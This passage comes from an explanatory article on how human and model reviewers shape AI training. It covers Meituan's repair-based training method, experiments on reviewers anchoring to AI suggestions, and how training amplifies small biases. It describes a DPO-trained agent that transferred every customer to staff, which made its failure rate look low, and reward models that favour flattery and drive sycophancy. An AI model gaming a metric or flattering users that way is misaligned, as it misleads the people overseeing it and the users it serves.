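GPT-5.6 Sol then repairs that one decision by rewriting it with as few changes as possible. Here, the repair might ask the customer to select the Merchant A order. It couldn't mention desserts, because the customer brought those up only in the next message. An external verifier checks that the model was at fault and that the repair corrects the fault, changes nothing else, and follows the rules in force on 1 August. A repair that passes was an acceptable decision at that point, but nobody knows whether it would have got the customer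 a refund.

Training then works much as in SDFT. The student receives only the conversation up to the cut, while the teacher also receives the diagnosis, the wrong decision and the repair. Because the student isn't given the repair, it doesn't have to copy GPT-5.6 Sol's wording. The loss covers only the 32 tokens to which the teacher assigns the highest probability at each position. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a teacher that never changed held the student back. CARE keeps its teacher fixed within a round but replaces it with the newest version at the start of every round.

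Some mistakes recur so often that they would dominate the training data. Meituan therefore usually keeps at most two repairs for each recurring situation in which customers keep asking to be transferred to staff, and at most five for each pattern of formulaic sympathy. The last round used 280 repairs.

### Who does the reviewing

| Judgement | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which conversations look suspicious | External model |
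| Whether the agent made a mistake | External model, with a separate model review |
| What caused the mistake | External model, with replays where possible |
| What the agent should have done | GPT-5.6 Sol, with a separate check |
| What to do with undecided cases | People, for some of them |
| How to fix wrong rules and broken tools | People |
| Whether to release a new version | People, after automated tests and a live comparison |
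| Whether the service was satisfactory | Customers, through star ratings |

CARE is therefore weak evidence about human review. People write the rules and approve each release, but they don't normally judge or correct individual replies, so the results can't show how a tired or prejudiced reviewer would affect the model. The person who approves a release also relies heavily on scores that other models helped produce.

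The external model may have consistent biases, and a second model could share them. Jiang and colleagues have not yet reported how well the external model's verdicts match human annotators' in the languages that CARE serves. An organisation with human reviewers could still adopt the rest of the method by sorting failures by cause, correcting only the first wrong decision and keeping hindsight out of the correction, whether a person or a model writes it.

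### Changing rules and the release test

Meituan's business owners can change the rules at any time, and the deployed model has to follow the new rules from its input alone. Later training sets mix cases from before and after a change, each with the rules that applied to it, so that the model learns to follow whatever rules it receives.

Jiang and colleagues concede that the benefit of this mixture is "argued rather than measured". They test each candidate only on the latest rules, and they have not measured how well a deployed version follows a change made after its training. They plan to test whether future candidates can follow each of several versions of the rules. Until then, the tests can also miss forgetting that does not show up under the current rules.

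When the rules change, software generates a new set of simulated cases from them and uses the same set for every candidate. A model plays the customer, and a separate program keeps the order records. An agent that promises a refund gets credit only if the records show that it issued one. The inspection system then checks the same conversations for mistakes along the way, including poor language or a lack of empathy. The release score combines both results:

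$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left[A + (100 - R)\right]$$

Here $A$ is the percentage of simulated cases that the candidate passed, and $R$ is the percentage with confirmed failures. A candidate must at least match the deployed version on this score before the live comparison and human approval. Meituan keeps the previous version as a fallback.

The live condition is less precise. Meituan judges whether a version meets it mainly by customer satisfaction, and also monitors how often the agent transfers customers to staff. But Jiang and colleagues give no limit on how far a new version may trail GPT-5.4, and one version served part of the traffic for a week while trailing by 8 points.

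### Results over five rounds

V0 imitated GPT-5.4's logs, and each later version comes from one round of repairs. Figures are percentages, except the release score and the satisfaction gap, which is in percentage points.

| Version | In service (2026) | Simulated cases passed | Confirmed failures | Release score | Satisfaction gap to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | | 96.80 | 4.60 | 96.10 | |
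| V0 | 30 July–11 August | 93.00 | 6.42 | 93.29 | −4.57 |
| V1 | 11–18 August | 93.12 | 4.35 | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| V2 | 18–27 August | 94.58 | 4.72 | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| V3 | 27 August–4 September | 95.30 | 4.47 | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| V4 | 10–24 September | 95.17 | 4.11 | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| V5 | 5–15 October | 94.10 | 1.97 | 96.07 | +1.73 |

Confirmed failures fell in the first and last rounds and barely changed in between. V1 to V4 each had roughly 23 to 26 failures in 559 cases, while V5 had 11. GPT-5.4 had about 26, and the difference between it and V5 is unlikely to be due to chance. All counts except V5's are approximate because some of the published rates don't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 559.

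V5 also passed six fewer simulated cases than V4. The release score counts a failed simulation and a confirmed failure equally, so V5's 12 fewer confirmed failures outweighed this loss. If Meituan had counted each failed simulation twice, the two versions would have tied. The weights are a business judgement, because a failed simulation can mean the customer never got the refund, while some confirmed failures concern only the tone or language of a reply.

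The fall from 6.42% to 1.97% probably overstates the improvement in service. The same inspection procedure grades new versions and finds the failures they learn from, although it uses different conversations for each. A model can therefore learn to avoid what the procedure flags, whether or not customers care about it. The procedure also misses some mistakes, so the true rates may be higher for every version. The share of simulated cases passed depends more on the order records. It rose by only 1.1 points from V0 to V5, and V5 still trailed GPT-5.4 by 2.7 points. This measure is also uncertain, because Jiang and colleagues have not checked how closely the simulated customers resemble real ones.

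Star ratings are the most independent evidence, but there were few of them. V5's 1.7-point lead over GPT-5.4 is not significant (p = 0.47), and the implied 95% interval runs from about 3 points below GPT-5.4 to 6 points above it, so "parity" could still include a noticeable deficit. V1 also had a better release score than V0 on the offline tests, but a wider satisfaction gap in the star ratings.

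Meituan's engineers also changed the software around the model during these months. They applied each change to both models at the same time, so the live comparison with GPT-5.4 remains fair. But the software changes may account for some of the improvement from V0 to V5.

The savings are clearer. V5's median reply time was 27.7% shorter than GPT-5.4's, and full replacement would cut the cost per service order by 70.5%. The cost figure excludes research, storage, network traffic and the extra staff who run the in-house model.

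### Two methods that collapsed

To test whether self-distillation was necessary, Jiang and colleagues also trained V4 with SFT and with DPO, using the same 280 repairs and the same training budget. The SFT model called tools without stopping, and the team abandoned it after one test case. The DPO model transferred customers to support staff in its first turn and passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.

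The DPO model nevertheless had a confirmed-failure rate of 1.88%, slightly lower than V5's, because an agent that transfers everyone immediately has few chances to make other mistakes. Its release score was only 56.6, but a company that looked only at confirmed failures would have preferred it to V5.

Jiang and colleagues blame the small number of repairs. SFT trains the model to fit every word of a fixed text, and 280 texts do little to preserve its behaviour in other situations. In self-distillation, the teacher's predictions mostly match the student's except where the diagnosis matters, so most tokens cause little change.

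Better tuning might have helped, and the comparison was uneven in this respect. The team tried four variants of the self-distillation loss but reports no search for better SFT or DPO settings. Even self-distillation was sensitive to its settings. The four variants had release scores from 94.56 to 96.07, and two of them scored below V4, so Meituan's own rule would have rejected them. (Their failure counts come from separate reviews that the team did not finalise in the same way, so small differences mean little.)

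Tuning the hyperparameters could certainly have prevented the SFT collapse, since a run gentle enough to leave V4 almost unchanged would have scored about 95.5. It's less certain that SFT could also have learned the repairs. The learning rate may not have been the main problem. Self-distillation used a peak of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, and if SFT used the same, its rate was half the one that had worked for V0 and in the gentler tool experiment by Joshi and colleagues. But the batches had only 4 examples instead of V0's 32, and the model went through the data three times instead of once. A formatting error could also have caused the endless tool calls, for example if the training text lacked the marker for the end of a turn.

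Other researchers have found that tuning matters, though in less extreme cases. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) revisits four published comparisons and finds that tuning raised the SFT scores by 1.3 to 6.9 points. Gains of that size can decide a close comparison, but they don't show whether SFT can recover from a complete collapse. A fairer test for CARE would resemble the one in *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026), which compares self-distillation with SFT runs at seven learning rates on both what the models learned and what they retained.

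DPO may be harder to fix, because CARE's repairs are small by design, which leaves the two replies in a pair similar. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that when a model represents the two replies similarly, DPO tends to make both less likely and a third more likely. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" much more likely. In another of the paper's experiments, training Llama 3 8B to prefer refusing unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred replies also lose probability on test data, so the effect can extend beyond the training pairs.

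In CARE, the immediate transfer to staff could be such a third reply. Nobody has tested this, and similar wording doesn't always mean the model represents two replies similarly. If it is the cause, a lower learning rate might only slow the drift. Razin and colleagues had more success removing the most similar pairs than adding an SFT term to the loss. But Meituan could lose many of its 280 repairs that way, since CARE deliberately keeps each repair close to the original mistake.

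## How reviewers err when the model answers first

At Meituan, people seldom judge individual replies, but at Airbnb and in the shop with the kettle, staff read the model's answer before settling on their own. Anchoring, which Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, can therefore pull their decision towards the model's. An anchored reviewer tends to undercorrect, accepting a wrong output. Reviewers can also overcorrect by changing a right one, as the shop's new hire did with ten good drafts.

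Two large experiments from 2025 measured how people handle a model's suggestions. The researchers preregistered both, recording their hypotheses and methods before they collected the data.

### When the majority follows the model

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, recruited 410 crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay. Their main task was to label 200 quotes from New Yorkers discussing the pandemic and their decisions about vaccines. The workers ticked whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Employers" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a label normally counted if at least three chose it.

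One group saw only the quote. A second also saw GPT-4's labels in a line of text. A third saw the same line with a note that the suggestions came from AI. For a fourth group, the interface had already highlighted GPT-4's labels. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that the reviewers also chose.

| Reviewers who had to agree | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
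| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

A majority vote normally removes much of the random error, because five people rarely make the same mistake by chance, but it doesn't remove an error that all five took from the same suggestion. All five agreed on GPT-4's labels most often (38%) when the interface had highlighted them in advance. A company that treats agreement between reviewers as a sign of quality would conclude that the suggestions had greatly improved the labels.

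The suggestions didn't save time. Reviewers took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, though those who saw suggestions also had to rate them, which may explain the difference. These reviewers felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did about as well as the control group on simple test questions.

The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. Without them, the label "Basing decisions on data" applied to 4 quotes and "Getting back to normal" to 16. With GPT-4's suggestions listed as text, "Basing decisions on data" rose to 19 and tied with "Getting back to normal". A health department reading the second set of results might put more effort into publishing statistics.

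GPT-4's measured performance also improved, although its labels didn't change. Schroeder and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that the model found. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the unaided majority's labels and 0.79 against the assisted majority's. Llama 3.1 70B likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the assisted labels came from people who had seen its suggestions. A fair test therefore needs labels from people who haven't seen the model's output.

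It's less clear that the assisted labels were worse. The task is subjective, and unaided reviewers often disagreed with each other, so some suggestions may have helped reviewers notice labels they would have overlooked. GPT-4 and Llama also agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with the unaided majority. This could mean the unaided reviewers were careless, or that both models applied the labels differently from most people. The quotes on which the two models disagreed would help settle this. If reviewers sided with whichever model's suggestions they had seen, they were following the model rather than noticing what they had missed. The paper doesn't report that comparison.

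### Planted errors

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with right answers. They asked 2,784 crowd workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The figures were presented as an AI's suggestions, but the researchers had prepared them all by hand, so they knew which ones were wrong and why.

Each reviewer checked ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong, depending on the group. The other seven, four wrong and three right, came in random order, and only these counted towards the reviewer's score. Half the reviewers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. Everyone received £1.95, and half could also win a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate tenth.

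The experiment gives exact definitions of the two kinds of error:

$$u = \frac{\text{wrong outputs accepted}}{\text{all wrong outputs}}, \qquad o = \frac{\text{right outputs rejected}}{\text{all right outputs}}$$

where $u$ is the undercorrection rate and $o$ the overcorrection rate.

Reviewers caught 82% of the errors with a wrong digit and about 77% of those with a figure from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of the errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. On one table, only 21% of reviewers accepted a correct suggestion, because recognising that it was correct required knowing two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity.

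Each of these percentages is based on very few of the ten tables, so one confusing report could have changed them a lot. The pattern still matters for the shop. A reviewer can spot a misspelt name without knowing the refund policy, but one who hasn't learned the £50 rule may both approve "return the kettle" and change "keep the kettle".

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the missed errors came from anchoring. Some reviewers would probably have got the hardest tables wrong on their own.

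About 1,230 of the reviewers had answered six questions about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they rejected more correct suggestions. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The bonus made no meaningful difference, perhaps because reviewers were already trying hard or thought they had little chance of winning it.

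In this experiment, starting with three wrong suggestions didn't make reviewers noticeably more careful with the next seven either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by contrast, cites research showing that people's early experience of a system strongly shapes how they use it later.

Reviewers who had to supply a corrected figure were more likely to accept wrong suggestions, as Beck and colleagues stress in their abstract, but they were no less accurate overall. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other reviewers, and the difference disappeared after controlling for reviewers' characteristics. The extra work discouraged them from rejecting suggestions, right or wrong, so they missed more errors but also changed fewer correct figures.

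### When review adds more errors than it removes

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. Neither paper contains the calculation that follows, but it takes only simple arithmetic. Let $e$ be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, and suppose that a reviewer who rejects a wrong output always replaces it with a right one. The share still wrong after review is

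$$eu + (1-e)o$$

The first term counts the errors that reviewers miss and the second the good outputs that they spoil. Review improves the outputs only if this total is smaller than $e$, which means that

$$e > \frac{o}{1-u+o}$$

Suppose the shop's reviewers miss 30% of errors and spoil 10% of good drafts, so $u = 0.3$ and $o = 0.1$. The break-even point is then $0.1/0.8$, or 12.5%. The table shows what happens to 400 drafts.

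| Model's error rate | Wrong before review | Errors missed | Good drafts spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 120 | 36 | 28 | 64 |
| 12.5% | 50 | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| 5% | 20 | 6 | 38 | 44 |

As the model improves, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct drafts to spoil. When the model's error rate is 5%, review more than doubles the number of wrong replies. Reviewers change 52 drafts, 14 for the better and 38 for the worse, so almost three quarters of the corrections available for training are wrong.

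The shop could avoid this by reviewing only the drafts most likely to be wrong, because whether review helps depends on the error rate among the drafts that people check. Suppose a screening step picks out 40 of the 400 drafts, including 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Reviewers fix 7 of those 10 and spoil 3 of the 30 good drafts, which leaves 16 errors, compared with 20 without any review and 44 after reviewing everything.

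The formula also suggests that the implications of two of Beck and colleagues' results depend on how often the model is wrong. In the seven tables that counted, 57% of the suggestions were wrong, so readiness to reject them helped. With a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the sceptics' extra overcorrections might outweigh their extra catches. Requiring a corrected figure might be more useful with such a model, because it reduced overcorrection.

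This assumes that $u$ and $o$ stay the same as the model improves, but they may not. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a 2016 finding by Lyell and Coiera that people over-rely on automation more often when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Reviewers who come to trust the shop's model might therefore miss more errors but also leave more good drafts alone. If $u$ rose to 0.6 and $o$ fell to 0.02, the break-even point would drop to about 4.8%. Reviewing a model with 5% errors would then barely change the error rate.

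### Rates from two other experiments

The values of 0.3 and 0.1 are invented, and reviewers in some experiments did much worse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars decided whether the asking price in an advert was reasonable. They all saw GPT-5.1's verdict, which was right for 75% of the cars according to three independent experts. Some also got an explanation, separate verdicts (one based on the photographs and one on the technical details), or both.

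In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 crowd workers to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Under the guidelines, praise is effective if it names what the student did well and credits effort rather than ability. The researchers arranged the cases so that GPT-4 was right in 80% of them.

The break-even points below come from applying the formula to the published rates. For the tutors and crowd workers, the figures are for GPT-4's verdict without an explanation.

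| Reviewers | Model wrong | $u$ | $o$ | Break-even | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car buyers, overall verdict only | 25% | 56.2% | 32.2% | 42% | 38% |
| Car buyers, separate verdicts and explanations | 25% | 64.6% | 22.6% | 39% | 33% |
| Trained tutors | 20% | 66.0% | 20.6% | 38% | 30% |
| Crowd workers | 20% | 75.5% | 13.4% | 35% | 26% |

In every row, the model alone would have made fewer errors than the people who reviewed it. Across all groups in the car experiment, people overruled the model in 30.5% of cases and were wrong to do so about twice as often as they were right.

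Both tasks call for judgement, and in Chen and colleagues' experiment people working alone were right only about 70% of the time. Staff who check a refund against a written policy should have a much lower overcorrection rate. To confirm this, the shop would have to mix some drafts it already knows to be right or wrong into the normal work, then count how many errors its reviewers miss and how many good drafts they change.

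The car buyers who had both the separate verdicts and the explanations agreed with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. The extra information didn't make them more discerning. They made better decisions overall mainly because the model was usually right.

The tutoring experiment also measured how people answered without seeing GPT-4's verdict, which Beck and colleagues could not do. When GPT-4 was wrong, tutors gave the same wrong answer 52% of the time on their own and 66% of the time when they saw the verdict. For crowd workers, the figure rose from 54% to 76%. So most of the "undercorrection" would have happened anyway, and the verdict added 14 to 22 percentage points. When GPT-4 was right, seeing the verdict reduced tutors' errors from 25% to 21% and crowd workers' from 22% to 13%.

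### Experts and crowd workers

The expert tutors accepted fewer bad suggestions than the crowd workers, but they also rejected more good ones and finished with lower accuracy, 70% against 74%. At the rates in the table, the tutors would be more accurate than the crowd workers only if the model were wrong more than 43% of the time. This may be why relying less on the model helped reviewers in Beck and colleagues' experiment, where over half the suggestions were wrong, but hurt them in this one.

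However, the tutors are a poor test of expertise, because without AI they were no more accurate than the crowd on this task.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases a wrong suggestion led an expert to abandon an earlier correct answer. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Time pressure made everyone rely on it more, which is a concern for support staff with customers waiting.

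Training may help people use advice more sensibly. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public of similar age and education. Everyone tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less likely to follow the algorithm when they shouldn't. Their course teaches them about AI and military decisions, but the academy also selects its students, so the comparison can't show that the teaching caused the difference.

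None of these studies tested people on their own employer's rules, where the shop's staff should have their greatest advantage. The crowd workers who missed 69% of the rule-based errors had first seen the rules only a few minutes earlier. Schroeder and colleagues also used crowd workers as reviewers, and they leave open whether experts would follow suggestions as readily.

### Changing the review screen

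The most direct remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the model's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that this reduces over-reliance on AI but does not give the size of the effect. Mishra and colleagues note that such methods also demand more effort from people.

*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how annotators at Duolingo, the language-learning company, decide what a sentence reveals about the speaker, such as whether the speaker is a parent or a vegetarian. The annotators make their own judgement first, and a senior expert then reviews some of the cases where a model disagrees. Duolingo did not measure whether this reduced anchoring. GPT-4o had also helped to draw up the annotators' guidelines, so a model could still have influenced their initial judgements.

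A first answer doesn't remove the model's influence either. The pathologists had already judged every image alone, yet the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much in their final answer as their own earlier one. But recording the first answer does make the influence measurable. For a numerical judgement, researchers often use the weight of advice,

$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

where $I$ is the initial estimate, $A$ the advice and $F$ the final answer. If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and the final answer is 50%, then $w = 0.5$. A value of 0 means that the advice had no effect, and 1 means that the person adopted it completely.

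Writing a full reply before seeing the draft would defeat the purpose of the shop's drafts. Staff could instead click "return" or "keep" before the draft appears, perhaps in one case out of twenty. This would take a few seconds and show how often the draft changes their minds.

Another approach is to show reviewers two conflicting outputs, so that they can't simply accept the one they are given. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) used this method to transcribe French medical directories from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Two models read each page. If they agree on an entry, such as a name or address, the system accepts it. If they differ, a person sees both versions beside the original image. A second pair of models and another person repeat the process, and a final reviewer resolves any remaining differences.

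On a test page with 380 fields, the single models got between 4.4% and 14.1% of words wrong. After human review, the error rates for the two pairs were 3.0% and 0.8%, and the final review lowered the rate to 0.3%. Yi argues that conflicting outputs reduce anchoring, but the experiment had no group that reviewed a single suggestion, so the improvement could have come from more checking alone.

Two models can also make the same mistake. Both models in the first pair misread the name "Taibout" as "Taitbout", so the system accepted it and nobody checked. The second pair produced "Taitbout" and "Taihout", and the reviewer chose "Taitbout", although both were wrong. If the shop gave two models the same outdated refund policy, they would probably agree on the wrong reply.

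The car experiment gives another reason for doubt. When the verdicts from the photographs and the technical details conflicted, showing the conflict did not change people's decisions. When the two verdicts agreed, people followed the overall verdict more, even though the researchers had made it equally accurate in both cases. But the screen still showed the overall verdict, so people could follow it and ignore the conflict. Airbnb's staff may behave differently because they see two complete replies in random order, with no indication of which one the system favours.

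A smaller change is to make reviewers choose an answer instead of approving or rejecting the model's. In *Project KALEIDOSCOPE*, Tan, Jaggi and colleagues (2026) built this into a tool for testing AI applications in Singapore's public sector. Reviewers see the label an LLM judge suggests but must pick one themselves from the full list. Eight people tried the tool in a three-week pilot, which did not measure the effect on errors.

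Schroeder and colleagues' experiment offers some indirect evidence that having to choose labels may weaken anchoring a little, though most of the effect remains. When reviewers saw GPT-4's suggestions as text and had to tick every label themselves, the majority still chose over 80% of its labels. All five reviewers agreed on as few as 28% of its labels in those groups, compared with 38% when the interface had highlighted them.

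Another advantage of choosing from a list is that agreeing and disagreeing take the same effort. This is harder to arrange when reviewers must write a new reply whenever they reject one. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the outputs and another write the corrections, so that nobody creates extra work for themselves by finding an error. They have not tested this, and the shop would need two people for every bad draft.

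An LLM judge that replaces the human reviewer can also be swayed by an earlier answer. Duricic and Lacic (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested LLM judges on company data that people had labelled correctly. Including an earlier, wrong label in the input blocked 48% of the judges' error corrections and turned about 10% of their correct judgements into wrong ones. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to ignore the label reduced the total effect. Meituan avoids this anchor by withholding earlier grades from the model that inspects its conversations.

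## How training can enlarge a small human bias

Several reviewers can make the same mistake because of anchoring or because they already share a bias. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) found that a model can be several times as biased as the people whose answers it learned from, and that people who then work with it become more biased themselves.

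### From 53% to 65%

Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. The faces came from a scale of 50 blended expressions, so every array had a right answer. Each person judged 100 arrays, half of them sadder than the midpoint of the scale and half happier. People answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

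The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on all 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, again evenly split. The network classified 65% of them as "more sad", so the bias had grown from 3 percentage points to 15.

The network was also slightly more accurate than the people, at 66% against 63%. Together with the shares of "more sad" answers, these figures imply the following error rates:

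| | Sad arrays called happy | Happy arrays called sad |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34% | 40% |
| Network | 19% | 49% |

The network made far fewer errors in one direction and more in the other. A company that checked only overall accuracy would have seen an improvement.

### Why the likeliest answer enlarges a bias

To find the cause, Glickman and Sharot trained the same network on three other sets of labels.

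| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct, with 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random, with 53% "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The last three sets have the same bias, but the network's bias grows as the labels become less accurate. A short derivation explains most of this. Let $\eta(x)$ be the chance that an array like $x$ gets the label "sad". The training loss is lowest when the network's predicted probability equals $\eta(x)$, as with SFT. But the network has to give one answer, and it gives the likeliest, so it says "sad" whenever $\eta(x)$ is above one half. The two biases are therefore

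$$b_{\text{labels}} = \mathbb{E}[\eta(x)] - \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad b_{\text{model}} = \Pr\left[\eta(x) > \tfrac{1}{2}\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

With the random labels, $\eta(x)$ is 0.53 for every array. The labels have a bias of 3 points, but the network classifies every array as "sad", which is a bias of 50 points. A model that sampled its answers would classify 53% of the arrays as "sad" and keep the bias at 3 points. Training for accuracy favours the more biased behaviour, because always answering "sad" matches 53% of the labels, while sampling matches only $0.53^2 + 0.47^2$, or 50.2%.

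People's answers fall between these extremes because some arrays are easier than others. In an invented example, 35 of 100 arrays are clearly sad, 35 are clearly happy and 30 are too close to call. If people get the clear ones right and say "sad" for 18 of the close ones, they say "sad" 53 times in total. A model that gives the most likely answer says "sad" for all 30 close arrays, which brings its total to 65.

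For the second set of labels, the derivation predicts no bias, because the 3% of labels that were switched are too few to outnumber the correct ones. The network's 3 points amount to only six more "sad" answers than it gave after training on correct labels, a difference that could be due to chance.

The shop's ten wrong kettle corrections were harmless because they were in the minority and the model always gave the most likely answer. When a slight majority of corrections contain the same mistake, a model that follows this rule makes that mistake every time.

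### What carries over to language models

The network learned from 5,000 labels and had two possible answers. A language model starts with much more knowledge, can write many different replies, and usually samples its words instead of always choosing the most likely one. The 15-point result is therefore weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a language model, but the derivation still applies to some ways of training and using one.

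Suppose the shop's policy lets staff offer either a refund or a replacement for a late parcel, and they offer the refund 53% of the time. After SFT, a well-fitted model sampled at temperature 1 would also offer it 53% of the time. But many systems use a lower temperature $T$, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ before rescaling. The share of refunds rises to 56% at $T = 0.5$, 77% at $T = 0.1$, and 100% at zero.

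SFT doesn't always reproduce the proportions in its data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the outputs of fine-tuned models can be either less or more varied than the texts they learned from, depending on the model and dataset.

Preference optimisation can enlarge a bias even if the model samples at the ordinary temperature of 1, because a small value of DPO's parameter $\beta$ has the same effect as a low temperature. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through the case in which reviewers prefer one kind of reply 53% of the time instead of 50%. Under DPO's assumed rule, this is a score difference of $\log(0.53/0.47)$, or 0.12. In an ideally trained model, the odds of the preferred reply rise by a factor of $e^{0.12/\beta}$. If the two replies began equally likely, the preferred one ends at 53%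 with $\beta = 1$, 77% with $\beta = 0.1$ and 92% with $\beta = 0.05$.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that such a shift could come from reviewers working under stress. If stress moved the preferences behind a fifth of the labels by 15 points, the overall shift would be 3 points. They chose these numbers for illustration and have not shown that stress has this effect.

How much a bias grows also depends on the model's starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula for any unwanted trait, which they apply to agreement with users' false beliefs. If a share $p$ of the old model's replies have the trait, and $p'$ is the share after ideal training, then

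$$p' - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over replies with the trait, $m_0$ is the same average over the others, and $r$ is the learned score. (Their own $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here.) With a score difference of 0.12 and $\beta = 0.1$, a trait that starts at 50% rises by 27 points, but one that starts at 1% rises by only about 2. A model that is already confident of the right answer is therefore mostly safe from a small bias. Because of the exponential, a few very high-scoring replies can also spread a trait when $\beta$ is small, even if replies with that trait score worse on average.

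Some evidence suggests that preference training narrows what models write. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), earlier work by Liu traced the narrowing to preference optimisation and not to supervised fine-tuning. After preference training, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, got answers that all meant essentially the same thing. This measures variety, though, so a model that always gave the one correct answer would also score as narrow.

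### What preference models reward

Many trainers put a preference model, either a reward model or an LLM judge, between the reviewers and the language model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models favor five features more than people do: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote answers to strengthen one feature at a time while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and their majority vote was taken as the human preference.

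On average across the five features, the reward models tended to favor the response with more of a feature (correlation +0.36), while people mildly disfavored it (−0.12). The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of the comparisons.

The training data seems to be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in over half of the test pairs for jargon, but matched people's choices fairly well for lists. The models picked the list in 89.5% of pairs, and people judging the same pairs also liked lists.

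The test may also make the models look more extreme than their scores are, because it counts which answer scored higher and ignores the margin. A reward model that had learned exactly the 54.4% preference for jargon would score the jargon answer slightly higher in every pair that differed only in jargon. This is another case of the likeliest-answer effect, and it would matter in a system that writes several drafts and sends the highest-scoring one. The comparison with the training data is also imprecise, because different people judged different answers in that data.

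Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training pairs in which the losing answer had an exaggerated feature. The reward models' conflicts with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon. Conflicts rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery. The reward models had not favoured either of these features more than people did, so the new pairs made them too averse to both. Trainers therefore need to measure whether a model has a bias before they try to remove it.

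### When feedback stays bounded

A biased model can also affect later training data, for example when staff send its drafts unchanged. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, asked how far a bias can grow in this way. In their set-up, each round adds $m$ new examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the current model, and the next model trains on everything collected so far. Let $\delta$ be the most that training can add to the bias already in the data. They prove that the model's bias never differs from the original human one by more than

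$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

provided that $\delta$ doesn't grow as the dataset does. If people label 1,000 of every 5,000 new examples and $\delta$ is 2 points, the bias can grow by at most 10 points, however many rounds follow. Without new human labels, there is no limit.

$\delta$ is small for a model that samples from well-fitted probabilities, but it can be large for a model that always gives the likeliest answer. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs in which nobody could tell a doctor from a nurse. If two thirds of the photographs are labelled "nurse", a model that always gives the likeliest answer will label all of them "nurse", while a sampling model will keep the proportion at two thirds.

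Their experiments mostly fit this account. The table shows the runs in which the model labelled 80% of the new examples.

| Task | First model | Last model | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pictures labelled "dog" (50% in the data) | about 50% | 0.8 points higher | 90 |
| Share of people labelled female, in activities where 70% of labels are | 90% | 97% | 16 |
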